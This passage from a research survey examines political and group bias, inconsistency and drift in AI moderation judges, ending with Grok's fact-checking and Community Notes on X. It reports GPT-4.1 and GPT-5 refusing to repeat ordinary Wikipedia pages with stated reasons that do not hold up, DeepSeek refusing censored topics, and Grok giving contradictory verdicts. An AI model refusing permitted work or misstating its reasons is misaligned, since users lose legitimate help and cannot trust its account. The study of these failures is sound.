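Resistance to personas helps if someone slips a politically slanted instruction into the judge's prompt, but it doesn't make the judge neutral. If the model's default verdicts favour one side, the same resistance could make that bias harder to correct by prompting, much as judges in the previous section kept calling self-harm content unsafe when the policy said otherwise. Selvaganapathy and Nasim didn't test corrective instructions, so this is a guess.

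All of their models also handled irony badly and were overconfident. A common safeguard is to let the AI judge decide a post when its confidence is high and send the rest to people. Overconfidence weakens this safeguard because mistakes made with high confidence are not sent for review.

### From assigned leanings to built-in ones

Persona experiments measure how much a prompt can change a judge's verdicts. This matters because an operator controls the prompt and can change it at any time, as xAI has done with its chatbot Grok. The experiments can't show how the model leans when nobody assigns it a role, because it could be even-handed or biased by default whether the differences between personas are large or small.

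Training a political leaning into a model comes closer to the real concern than asking the model to play a partisan. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) did this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, training models further on partisan text and then using them to detect hate speech. Their examples include five posts that human labellers considered hateful. The left-leaning models flagged three that the right-leaning models missed: an insult to Muslims, abuse of women and a post that called same-sex marriage an impossibility. The right-leaning models flagged the two that the left-leaning models missed, a jibe at white men and a call to burn down religious sites, including the Vatican.

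The pattern resembles the defensive bias in the persona experiment, although these models weren't prompted to show it. But the researchers picked these posts to illustrate disagreement, so they don't show how common it was. The models are also several generations old, and companies do not deliberately train their judges on one party's news and forums. The experiment does show that a political leaning absorbed from training text can affect moderation verdicts.

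Researchers could find a current judge's default leaning by giving it no persona and running the paired-post test suggested earlier, for example with the same insult aimed once at Democrats and once at Republicans.

### Whether models favour their home countries

A model might also favor its home country in its verdicts, which worries governments whose citizens use foreign models. In March 2025, Chang, Weener and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Grok, the Chinese model DeepSeek and the French model Mistral to rate world leaders and countries on a scale from 1 to 5 (*Do language models favor their home countries?*, 2025).

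The ratings showed only limited favouritism. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the other models did, and higher in Chinese than in English. However, it rated Emmanuel Macron higher still, and of the countries and regions listed, it rated Taiwan and Japan highest. Mistral rated Macron no higher than the other models did. Grok rated Volodymyr Zelenskyy very positively, although Elon Musk, who owns the company behind it, was publicly criticising Zelenskyy at the time. Chang and colleagues conclude that much of a model's outlook probably comes from its training text, a good deal of which is in English and reflects Western coverage.

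DeepSeek's written reasoning suggests that its developer's rules also play a part. Before rating Xi, the model wrote that it should avoid commenting on his domestic policies. It then expressed resolute support for his leadership in its answer.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether a favourable view of a leader makes a model accept false claims about him. They told GPT-4o and DeepSeek how favourably to view each of six leaders, on a scale of 1 to 5, and then asked how far the models agreed with false or misleading statements. These included flattering claims, such as that Vladimir Putin rides bears, and attacks, such as that Xi Jinping was under house arrest during a coup.

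Both models agreed more with flattering falsehoods as their assigned view became more favourable. DeepSeek generally agreed less with attacks as its assigned view improved, but its rejection of the attacks on Xi and Macron didn't change at all. GPT-4o's agreement with attacks changed much less than its agreement with flattery. Chang and colleagues suspect that safety rules against insulting people keep models from endorsing attacks, whatever their view of the target. If so, a judge that favours a politician would be more likely to err by leaving up false praise than by removing false accusations.

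The paper presents this as evidence that a model's favouritism affects which misinformation it believes. But the researchers assigned the favouritism, so the experiment has the same limitation as the persona experiments. Without being told to, DeepSeek rates Xi higher than other models do, but this built-in difference is smaller than the range the researchers assigned, and the experiment did not test whether it makes DeepSeek accept more falsehoods about him. The experiment also used only one flattering and one hostile claim per leader, and at least one of these claims, that Zelenskyy is the "hero of our time", is partly a matter of opinion.

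### Changing the name attached to a claim

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tests whether models rate the same text differently when only its supposed author changes. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and one from Mistral) wrote a total of 4,800 short statements on 24 contentious topics, from lockdowns to the war in Gaza. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement ten times, from 0 to 100%, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One time, the prompt included no information about the author. The other nine times, it attributed the statement to a person, to a person from France, China or the United States, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models by name.

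When no author was named, every model gave average agreement ratings above 90%, both to its own statements and to other models'. This is some evidence that American, Chinese and European models do not hold very different views, although statements written by chatbots may be blander than what people post.

All four models agreed less with statements attributed to "a person from China" than with the same statements given no attribution. The drop was largest for DeepSeek, the Chinese model, whose average agreement fell by 6.2 points. On international politics, agreement fell by 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for o3-mini, while Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not statistically significant. On the war in Gaza, however, DeepSeek and Mistral agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese people and slightly less with those attributed to Americans.

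In one example, DeepSeek gave a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence a score of 85% when the author was described as "a person" and 0% when the author was described as "a person from China". It reasoned that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. The model apparently marked the text down for departing from the view it expected of a Chinese person, and a judge that moderated this way would be hardest on dissidents.

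Agreement is different from a moderation verdict, and a drop of a few points in agreement would rarely change a verdict. A drop from 85% to 0% could change one if the platform asked its judge whether a claim was credible. Both researchers work at the University of Zurich, whose news report on the study quotes Spitale as saying that language models should be "useful assistants, but never judges". The results support the less drastic step of leaving the author out of the prompt unless the policy makes the author relevant.

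News outlets may have a similar effect. In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied which articles models cite when they answer questions, and found that the outlet affected the choice more than what the article said. Choosing a citation is different from judging a post, but a fact-checking judge that searches the web also has to choose sources before it reaches a verdict.

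*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) tested whether models label a political statement differently depending on the party it names. Models labelled the tone of 200 statements in five versions each, one naming no party and the others each naming one of four Austrian parties, from the Greens to the far-right Freedom Party. In one version, the Greens stand for "a modern and objective immigration policy", and in another the Freedom Party does. A platform could run the same test by asking whether each version breaks its own policy, instead of asking about tone.

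Hiding the author makes some posts impossible to understand, such as those with reclaimed slurs. "I'm going to kill you" means something different from a friend in a game than from a stranger. A platform could run its judge both with and without the author's details and send a post to a human reviewer when the verdicts differ.

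## Comparisons between systems, target groups and repeated runs

A judge can be inconsistent without being biased. For example, one that decided every post by coin toss would favor neither side of a dispute. In moderation, inconsistency can mean that two systems disagree about the same post, that one system treats the same attack differently depending on its target, or that a system changes its answer after a rerun or an update.

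Some of these differences are noise, which nothing about the post explains. Others arise because one system has a lower threshold and is stricter about everything. Neither kind is evidence of a model's beliefs. That evidence has to come from differences that remain when the system, its threshold and the wording all stay the same.

### Seven systems and the same sentences

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, built about 1.3 million sentences from interchangeable parts. Each hostile sentence starts with "all" or "some", names one of 125 groups and adds one of about 55 insults, usually followed by a call to exclude or harm the group. Every group receives the same attacks. The total also includes some positive and neutral sentences made in the same way.

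They ran the sentences through seven systems. Four were general models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large. Two were moderation endpoints from OpenAI and Mistral, which score a text for different kinds of harm. The last was Google's Perspective API, an older service that scores toxicity and is being phased out.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for the hostile sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's endpoint. For attacks on "woke people", it ranged from 0.417 for OpenAI's endpoint to 0.943 for Mistral's.

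These gaps are hard to interpret because the systems do not share a scale. OpenAI's endpoint appears to flag texts at a score of about 0.40, and Mistral's at about 0.63. The average score for attacks on "woke people" is therefore just above OpenAI's threshold and far above Mistral's. OpenAI's scores were also widely spread, so its endpoint probably let many of these sentences through, but the averages don't show how many.

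Comparing two groups within one system avoids the problem of scale. The table gives the average scores that six systems assigned to identical attacks on two groups. These are the only systems with published figures for both groups.

| System | Christians | "Woke people" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral endpoint | 0.970 | 0.943 |
| OpenAI endpoint | 0.814 | 0.417 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 |
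| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 |
| Perspective API | 0.588 | 0.508 |

All six systems rated the attacks on Christians as more hateful, which is not what one would expect if they shielded the political left. General strictness can't explain a difference between groups within one system. For the general models, this difference is evidence of belief in the sense used here, because Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave them no definition of hate speech, so the models had to apply their own standards for which groups deserve protection.

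It is not evidence of belief-aligned enforcement, though, because the policy may treat the two groups differently. OpenAI's definition of hate lists religion as a protected characteristic but not political outlook, so its endpoint may just be following that definition. Much of the disagreement in the study seems to be about who is protected. Scores varied least for attacks based on sexual orientation and most for attacks on people with a certain level of education or a certain interest, such as animal rights activists. A platform's policy would normally specify who is protected, and the general models might disagree less if given such a policy.

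Most systems scored ordinary compliments close to zero, but some disagreed about sentences that praised a hate group or used a slur in a compliment. When a sentence praised members of the Ku Klux Klan, Mistral's endpoint scored it above 0.99 and OpenAI's scored it 0.03. When a sentence called Black people great but referred to them by a slur, Claude scored it between 0.855 and 0.998, and OpenAI's endpoint scored it between 0.018 and 0.142. In each case, the higher-scoring system was responding to the group or the slur and the lower-scoring one to the sentiment, and a moderation policy could reasonably be based on either.

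The general models also gave a yes-or-no verdict along with each score, and the score at which "no" turned into "yes" depended on the group. In Mistral Large it was about 0.4 for Christians and 0.5 for Asians. A platform that applies its own cut-off to the scores would therefore make different decisions from one that uses the model's verdicts, even with the same model and the same posts. (Mistral Large often refused to score sentences containing slurs, so its figures are less certain than the others.)

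Real posts are much less formulaic than these sentences, and newer versions have replaced all four general models. It is not known which systems the large platforms use, but Fasching thinks it "highly likely" that they use or are seriously considering these or similar ones, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*. The study therefore shows how much a platform's choice of system could matter, without measuring its actual effect on users.

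### The same attack on different groups

Newer models still treat some groups differently. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four models in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. It used HateCheck, a 2021 set of test sentences that includes 421 templates repeated in identical form for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Of the 421 templates, 325 are hateful and 96 are not.

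All four models did very well by the usual standard, with a balanced accuracy of at least 95%. Wang and Song then calculated how much more often each model missed hateful sentences about one group than the same sentences about the other six. For women, the difference was 8.3 percentage points in Hy4, 4.4 in DeepSeek and 1.6 in GLM. MiniMax missed only two hateful sentences about women. Researchers had reported the same weakness in trained classifiers in 2021.

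The models' explanations suggest that they sometimes miss hate speech against women because they treat it as a remark about one person, not a group. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech because it targets people for their gender identity, but described the same sentence about women as "personal dislike toward a specific individual", which it did not count as hate speech. Hy4 missed 30 templates for women that it caught for at least one other group, and 22 of them showed this contrast between a personal reading and a group reading. For DeepSeek, nine of 16 such templates did.

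Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt reduced the gap for women to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. Hy4 clearly used the definition, though. The definition doesn't mention immigration status, and adding it increased Hy4's gap for immigrants from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4's explanation for some of the new misses was that immigrants were not on the list.

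The same model judged the same words, so neither noise nor a different threshold explains the difference. It comes from something the models learned, though probably a belief about what the sentences mean more than one about harm. People complain about "that woman" or "women like you" in everyday quarrels far more often than they complain about "trans people like you", so a model may have learned to read such sentences as personal. That would explain why listing sex in the definition helped so little: the model already treats women as a protected group, but doesn't read the sentence as being about women in general. Some of the models' explanations fit this account less well. In one, the model accepted that the dislike was "based on gender" but excused it because it lacked dehumanisation or calls to violence, which the model didn't require for trans people. Either way, nothing in the experiment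 suggests that the models agree with contempt for women.

All four models come from Chinese developers, and the sentences are templates. The result shows that some current models still have the fault, but MiniMax avoided it.

Wang and Song also found an apparent bias that came mostly from the choice of test sentences. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But eight of the 13 errors on sentences about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On identical templates, the excess for Black people was 3.6 points. When an audit uses different sentences for each group, a gap in error rates can therefore result from the test set rather than from prejudice.

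Chance and Chang tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three such slurs. At least five members of the community concerned had labelled each post as reclaimed or derogatory. The systems' agreement with the majority label, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between −0.10 and 0.30. It was lowest for the n-word, where nearly every system agreed with the community less often than expected by chance. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed post. Chance and Chang conclude that whether a reclaimed post stays up depends more on which vendor the platform uses than on any stated policy.

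The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the community members were told to assume that the author belonged to their group, and the basic prompt did not mention this. A longer prompt that added this assumption and definitions improved the results of GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's moderation system, but worsened those of two other models. WildGuard is also designed to screen requests to chatbots, and most of the models are at least two years old. The errors may matter just as much to the people they harm, but the findings are better evidence of missing context than of hostility toward any community.

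An author's dialect can change a verdict too. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) added signs of the speaker's ethnicity to texts and counted how often verdicts on hate speech flipped. Dialect features caused more flips than explicit statements of the speaker's ethnicity, and the number of flips varied between ethnicities. Larger models flipped their verdicts less often. Leaving the author's name out of the prompt, as suggested earlier, would not remove this effect, because the dialect is part of the post.

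### Equally accurate models that disagree

Systems can also disagree by chance alone. Palla and colleagues compared two playlist prompts that were almost equally accurate but blocked different requests, which is an example of predictive multiplicity. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) had already applied that idea to moderation in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* and measured how large the effect can be.

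Researchers trained the same toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the starting values of part of the model and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions whose accuracy was close to or better than that of a published model. When these versions judged texts from four public collections, at least two of them disagreed on 34% of the texts. For the 16 retained versions of a second classifier, trained on other data, the figure was 24%.

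If a platform replaced one version with an equally good one, far fewer than 34% of its verdicts would change. The 34% includes every text on which even one of the 35 versions gave a different verdict from the rest, although in that case only 34 of the 595 possible pairs of versions disagree. Gomez and colleagues also report that two versions disagreed, on average, on 8.3% of texts for the first classifier and 6.9% for the second.

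Belief can't explain these differences, because the versions had the same design and were trained on the same examples. So when two AI judges disagree about a political post, their disagreement alone is not evidence that either is biased toward one side.

Noise can still affect some groups more than others. In the second classifier, changing the seed altered the verdict on 38% of statements about race but 20% of statements attacking women or men. Gomez and colleagues consider this discriminatory, and compare it to a court in which the judge tosses a coin more often in some groups' cases. Versions also disagreed about some texts on which every human labeller had agreed, so the difficulty of the texts doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

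Much of the disagreement came from the difficulty of the test posts. Researchers had designed several of the collections to be hard for classifiers, and the published model was only 58% accurate on one of them. Ordinary posts, most of which are plainly harmless, would produce much less disagreement. The classifiers were also far smaller than the language models used as AI judges. A platform that uses an AI judge doesn't normally train it several times with different random seeds, but it faces the same kind of choice when it picks one of several equally accurate models or prompts.

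### Answers that change over time

A judge's verdicts may change after a platform has chosen it. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) tracked several systems through the summer of 2025. About every two weeks, they asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues, and recorded which pages each model refused. They also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation endpoint every week. Refusing to repeat a text is different from ruling that a post breaks a policy, so only the endpoint's results concern moderation directly.

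The endpoint gave constant results between its published updates, while the general models changed without announcement. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusals on one topic concerning Israel rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusals in the abortion category rose from zero to 20%. Dai and colleagues note that both subjects were in the news and that OpenAI may have been responding to outside pressure, but they have no direct evidence. The numbers are also small, and the rise for abortion came from two pages.

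Dai and colleagues ran some prompts 100 times each on GPT-4.1 to find out whether such a change could be due to chance. The model refused to repeat "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", a page chosen for comparison. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had never refused that page in the regular checks.

A page like that one shows why a single run is poor evidence that a policy has changed. If a model refuses 75% of the time, two runs will give different results 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25), even if the model hasn't changed. The same holds for a moderation judge and a borderline post. A user who posts the same text twice might have only one copy removed, and an auditor who tests each post once before and once after an update will find changes that the update did not cause. As described earlier, rewording the policy can also change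 the judge's decisions.

The stated reasons for refusing did little to explain the changes. GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in about 70% of its refusals, but it repeated hundreds of pages that were longer than one it had refused as too long.

DeepSeek, on the other hand, was very stable. When prompted in English, it gave inconsistent answers on only seven of the 3,121 pages, compared with 173 for GPT-4.1. Yet it refused about 31% of the pages on subjects that are heavily censored in China, while GPT-5 refused 0.4%. This difference is too large and too regular to be noise. It could reflect what the model learned or a rule its developer imposed, perhaps through a separate filter, since many of the refusals came as error codes instead of written answers.

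A platform can protect itself against unannounced changes to its judge by staying on one version, if the developer allows this, or by regularly retesting the judge several times on each of a set of posts with known verdicts.

### One model on every platform

Using the same system on every platform would remove disagreement between systems, but it could be worse than the disagreement. Creel and Hellman (2022) explain why in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, which is about hiring and lending. They begin with a manager who interviews only applicants wearing purple shoelaces. They call such a rule arbitrary because it serves the manager's own aims badly, but they argue that it doesn't wrong the people it excludes, since nobody owes it to others to pursue their own aims efficiently. A rejected applicant can try the next employer, who will have different quirks.

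When one program makes the hiring decision for every employer, a person it wrongly rejects is shut out of a whole area of life. Exclusion on that scale requires a justification, which an arbitrary rule can't provide and even a sensible rule may not. Creel and Hellman therefore object more to the uniformity of the errors than to their arbitrariness. They add that separate programs can have the same effect if their makers trained them on the same data.

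Suppose the rules of five platforms all permit a post, and each platform's judge wrongly removes 5% of permitted posts. If the judges make their errors independently, the probability that all five remove the post is 0.05^5, or about three in ten million. If all five platforms use the same judge in the same way, the probability is 5%.

| | Five independent judges | One shared judge |
|---|---|---|
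| Removed on all five platforms | 0.00003% | 5% |
| Removed on at least one platform | 22.6% | 5% |
| Average number of removals per post | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The shared judge makes the same number of mistakes as independent judges, but concentrates them on fewer posts, which people then can't post on any other platform. With independent judges, more than four times as many posts are wrongly removed from at least one platform, but almost none are removed from all of them. If the errors follow from a speaker's dialect or opinions, the shared judge will also keep removing the same person's posts.

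Real systems lie somewhere between these extremes. Fasching and Lelkes found large differences between vendors, which suggests that platforms with different vendors would not silence all the same people. But the models' errors are not independent. In the HateCheck test, all four models were wrong about 26 of the 3,728 sentences, while independent errors would have produced about 2.7. Wang and Song found that 24 of the 26 were abuse of individuals or of groups without protected status, such as "You are human garbage". HateCheck doesn't count this as hate speech, but all four models did. The models apply a broader definition of hate speech than the test does, which is evidence that they share a belief about harm, although many platforms would remove such insults anyway under a rule against harassment.

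The complaint against arbitrary decisions is stronger in moderation than in hiring because platforms publish their rules. Creel and Hellman accept that people may be wronged when a decision-maker announces its criteria and then departs from them, because it has broken a promise or misled those who relied on it. On that view, even a single platform can wrong a user by removing a post that its rules permit. Gomez and colleagues argue that a removal decided by a random seed violates freedom of expression and fair procedure, whatever other platforms do and even if the verdict is correct.

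The comparison with hiring is weaker in other respects. Having a post removed usually does less harm than losing a job, and Creel and Hellman say that the wrong depends on how important the opportunity is. Platforms also have different policies, so a shared model with different prompts would not always give the same verdict. But different policies offer little protection if the model is hard to steer and gives nearly the same verdicts under all of them, as many judges did when Alloula and colleagues swapped the rules.

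Creel and Hellman's remedy is to keep several classifiers of similar accuracy and choose one at random for each decision. An applicant whom one classifier misjudges would then succeed with some employers. This suits moderation less well, because people can post the same thing again. If a quarter of the classifiers would let a violating post through, and the platform picks one at random each time, someone who posts it five times has a 76% chance of getting at least one copy through. A platform could prevent this by giving identical posts the same verdict, but then someone whose post was wrongly removed couldn't get a different verdict there by reposting it. If platforms use different classifiers from one another, each can be consistent in its own decisions, and someone whose post is removed from one still has a chance on another.

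## Records of AI fact-checking on X

Most platforms do not publish their AI judges' verdicts. X is an exception, at least for verdicts on truth. Since March 2025, users have been able to reply to a post with a question such as "@grok is this true?" and get a public answer from Grok, the chatbot of xAI (now SpaceXAI), which also runs X. Perplexity, an AI search company, has a similar account there. Researchers can count the answers and compare them with people's judgments of the same posts.

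Neither bot removes anything. The records therefore show how models judge truth in everyday use, but not how they would enforce a policy.

### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

The largest record is Renault, Mosleh and Rand's *@Grok Is This True?* (2026), which covers English-language requests to the two bots between February and September 2025. Its figures have changed between versions. The newest version, from September 2026, counts 1,555,275 requests, as Wack and Warren report in *Fact-check?* (2026). For that version, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 of the posts as true, false or uncertain. Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, compared with 59.3% agreement among the fact-checkers.

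An earlier version, from February 2026, used only 100 posts and had less favourable results. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, both significantly below the 64.0% agreement among the fact-checkers. In the newer figures, Grok agrees with a fact-checker about as often as another fact-checker does.

That is a low standard. If everyone used the three ratings equally often, they would agree 33% of the time by chance, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.37 for Grok and 0.39 for the fact-checkers. The two researchers who labelled the Bluesky posts had a kappa of 0.81. Posts that people doubt enough to ask about are evidently hard to rate, or at least hard to fit into three categories.

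In the February version, Grok and Perplexity gave the same verdict on 52.6% of the posts both rated and opposite verdicts on 13.6%. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Users from both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate.

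None of this shows whether either bot is politically biased. An agreement rate can hide errors that mostly go against one side, as the pooled figures did in the earlier example of 10,000 posts. Fact-checkers may also have political leanings. A model that learned from their articles would share those leanings and so agree with the fact-checkers more often.

Fact-checkers also choose what to check, which affects any test built from their published work. Wack and Warren examined about 116,000 verdicts from 39 fact-checking organisations and found that only 8% were "true". A program that never called anything true would therefore agree with the fact-checkers that the other 92% of claims did not deserve that rating. The choice of claims may also be partisan. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, rates Republican statements false about three times as often as Democratic ones, according to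 earlier research that Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs cite in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026). They leave open whether such gaps come from biased selection or from real differences in what each side posts.

Renault and his co-authors avoided part of this problem because X users had chosen the posts and the fact-checkers only rated them, but users' choices are partisan too. Both bots rate Republican posts as inaccurate more often, which could reflect a real difference in accuracy or a leaning that the bots share with each other and with fact-checkers. The paired-post test suggested earlier could separate the two explanations, but users' requests don't supply such pairs.

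### What Grok tells people who doubt a post

Wack and Warren randomly sampled 10% of the replies from January and February 2026 in which users asked Grok to check a post. They kept queries about posts that were still online and were not themselves replies, which left 36,675 queries about 29,294 posts. A small Claude model sorted Grok's answers by verdict.

Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 of the posts and judged 51.4% of them true. Including its other answers, it judged 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and declined to judge 2.1%. Some of the people asking were joking or mocking the post's author, but excluding queries that looked insincere raised the share of true verdicts only to 53.2%.

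The even split shows that Grok doesn't simply confirm or deny whatever people ask about, but it is weak evidence of how often Grok is right. To check Grok's accuracy, Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model search the web and judge a sample of the posts without seeing Grok's answers. When it reached a verdict, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Two models can make the same mistake, so these figures may overstate Grok's accuracy.

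Grok named a source or gave a link in 30.4% of its answers, referred vaguely to reports or searches in 59.8%, and gave no evidence in 9.8%. For about seven answers in ten, readers can't tell whether Grok based its verdict on something it found or on what it learned in training. This also makes it hard for researchers to determine how much Grok's beliefs affect its verdicts.

### How Community Notes decides what to display

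X has a second fact-checking system, Community Notes, in which volunteers write short corrections and other volunteers rate them. A majority of "helpful" ratings isn't enough for X to display a note. The raters who like it must include people who usually disagree. Chuai and colleagues give the formula that the system fits to all past ratings:

predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

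Here μ is the average rating, and i(rater) is how generous the rater is. The two f terms place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which in practice runs roughly from left to right. Their product is positive when the rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. i(note) is the helpfulness that viewpoint doesn't explain, and X displays a note if this number is high enough. When fitting the formula, the system penalises large i terms five times as heavily as large f terms, so it attributes ratings to viewpoint where possible.

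Suppose 40 left-leaning raters all find a note helpful (a rating of 1) and ten right-leaning raters all find it unhelpful (0). A second note gets 25 ratings from each side, and 70% on each side find it helpful. The first note has more support overall, 80% against 70%. But if the two sides sit at +1 and −1 on the viewpoint scale, and we ignore the penalties and differences in generosity, the first note scores only 0.5, because viewpoint accounts for the 0.5 added to that score on the left and subtracted on the right. The second note scores 0.7, its average on both sides, so it has a better chance of appearing.

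A displayed note means that people with opposed views found a correction helpful, whereas Grok's verdict is one model's answer to whether a claim is true. An accurate note can stay hidden because one side dislikes it. Readers can infer almost nothing about whether a post is true from the absence of a note, partly because X never displays notes in which volunteers vouch for a post. Volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample.

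The two standards can conflict even when nobody is wrong about the facts. X displayed 171 notes on posts that Grok had judged true. In 57.3% of them, the note said that the post's central claim was false, which is a direct contradiction. Another 37.4% left the central claim alone and objected to its framing, missing context, a minor detail or information that had gone out of date. (A Claude model sorted these notes, and nobody checked its work.)

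Agreement between raters with opposing views doesn't always last. In data from November 2022 to mid-2024, Chuai and colleagues found that X displayed 10.0% of notes at some point, and that 30.2% of those later disappeared. Once a note was visible, people who shared the note writer's outlook rated it up and people with the opposite outlook rated it down. Notes on posts by left-leaning authors were more likely to disappear. A model's verdict doesn't depend on votes, so a partisan campaign can't vote it down, but opposing raters also can't vote it down when it is wrong.

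### How rarely the two systems meet

Only 15.6% of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample had received any note, and 3.3% had a displayed one. Notes were displayed on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true, so Grok's verdicts and the displayed notes tend to agree.

Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (*Asking Grok*, 2026) found even less overlap in Grok's first three months on X. Of 69,157 posts that users asked Grok about, 4.9% received a note of any kind. The sample included jokes, general questions and requests for pictures. Among posts that users wanted Grok to verify, 10.0% received a note and 2.2% had one displayed, which is closer to the later figures.

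In 85.7% of the cases in which X eventually displayed a note on a post, someone had already asked Grok about it. The median note appeared 21 hours after the post, while Grok typically answered within three minutes of being asked. But the median Grok answer had only 44 views, so a single wrong answer usually reaches far fewer people than a note shown to everyone who sees the post.

### Notes written by AI

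*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that language models write notes alongside people, and that only people rate the notes. X adopted this design in September 2025. Outside developers can now run AI writers, and raters see a label on each AI-written note.

The Community Notes team at SpaceXAI describes the rules in Miller, Baxter and colleagues' *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). A new AI writer first submits 50 notes to automatic checks. At least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must pass a filter for abuse, and enough of them must score well with a model that predicts whether people will find a note helpful. After that, the number of notes it may submit each day depends on its hit rate:

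hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated not helpful) / all notes counted

A writer with 15 helpful notes, 5 unhelpful ones and 80 still undecided has a hit rate of 10% and can write 50 notes a day. A writer with a hit rate of 20% can write the maximum of 500 a day.

SpaceXAI itself runs the largest AI writer. Two versions of Grok research a post and draft notes, and other models discard drafts that people seem unlikely to rate as helpful. If the first ratings are poor, the system deletes the note. In June 2026, this writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed.

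People still decide which notes appear, but AI models now write many of the notes they rate. If Grok were slow to recognise one side's falsehoods, it would propose fewer notes on that side's posts, leaving raters fewer to vote for. Human writers fill some of these gaps. Among posts with a displayed note, 30% had no AI proposal and 42% had only AI proposals. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, objects that a project meant to give power to ordinary users has passed it to a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers.

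For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 notes by people on the same posts. Raters scored notes from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful). After adjusting for differences between individual raters and notes, the AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than the human notes among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. The AI notes may have leaned slightly left in content or wording, and right-leaning raters may also have trusted the AI label less. The experiment can't separate these explanations because every AI note carried the label.

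Studies disagree about whether X displays AI notes more often than human ones. In R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers seven months of data from all AI writers, X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. In Li and Bakker's test, it displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. Neither comparison is a clean measure of quality. R Street compared notes on different posts, and AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already questioned. Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts, but their AI writer usually submitted its notes after the human writers did, so its notes collected fewer ratings.

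### Contradictory answers during the Israel-Iran fighting

In June 2025, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, which its uploader claimed was real, drew 6.8 million views on X. Users asked Grok about it 353 times, and Grok replied 312 times, according to *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, an investigation by DFRLab, a research group that studies disinformation.

Grok gave users conflicting answers about whether a video posted on X showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport, sometimes confirming the damage to one user and denying it to another within the same minute. Before X displayed a note on the post, 31% of the answers said that the video showed damage at the airport. Others placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and some relied on text that did not appear in the video. After the note appeared, Grok cited it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, but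 still occasionally called the footage real.

A fixed belief about Israel or Iran can't explain opposite answers to nearly the same question a minute apart. This inconsistency is the kind of noise described in the previous section. It is worse here because each user sees only one answer and has no reason to suspect that the next person got the opposite.

A second fake video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, fooled Grok for a different reason. Grok found accurate reports of Iranian strikes from CNN, CBS and *Newsweek* and took them as support for the video, but they showed only that strikes had happened, not that this footage was genuine. An AI judge that searches for evidence can therefore be misled even when every source it finds is reliable.

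Grok was consistent about another rumour, that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. It said in more than 170 answers that it could not verify the claim. DFRLab chose these cases because they had gone viral, so they don't show how often Grok contradicts itself on ordinary posts.

People wrote all the notes Grok cited that June. A Grok-based writer now produces half of the displayed notes, so Grok may sometimes cite a correction that another copy of Grok wrote. Raters from both sides will have approved that correction, but it is less independent as evidence than it looks.

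### Real news that Grok called false

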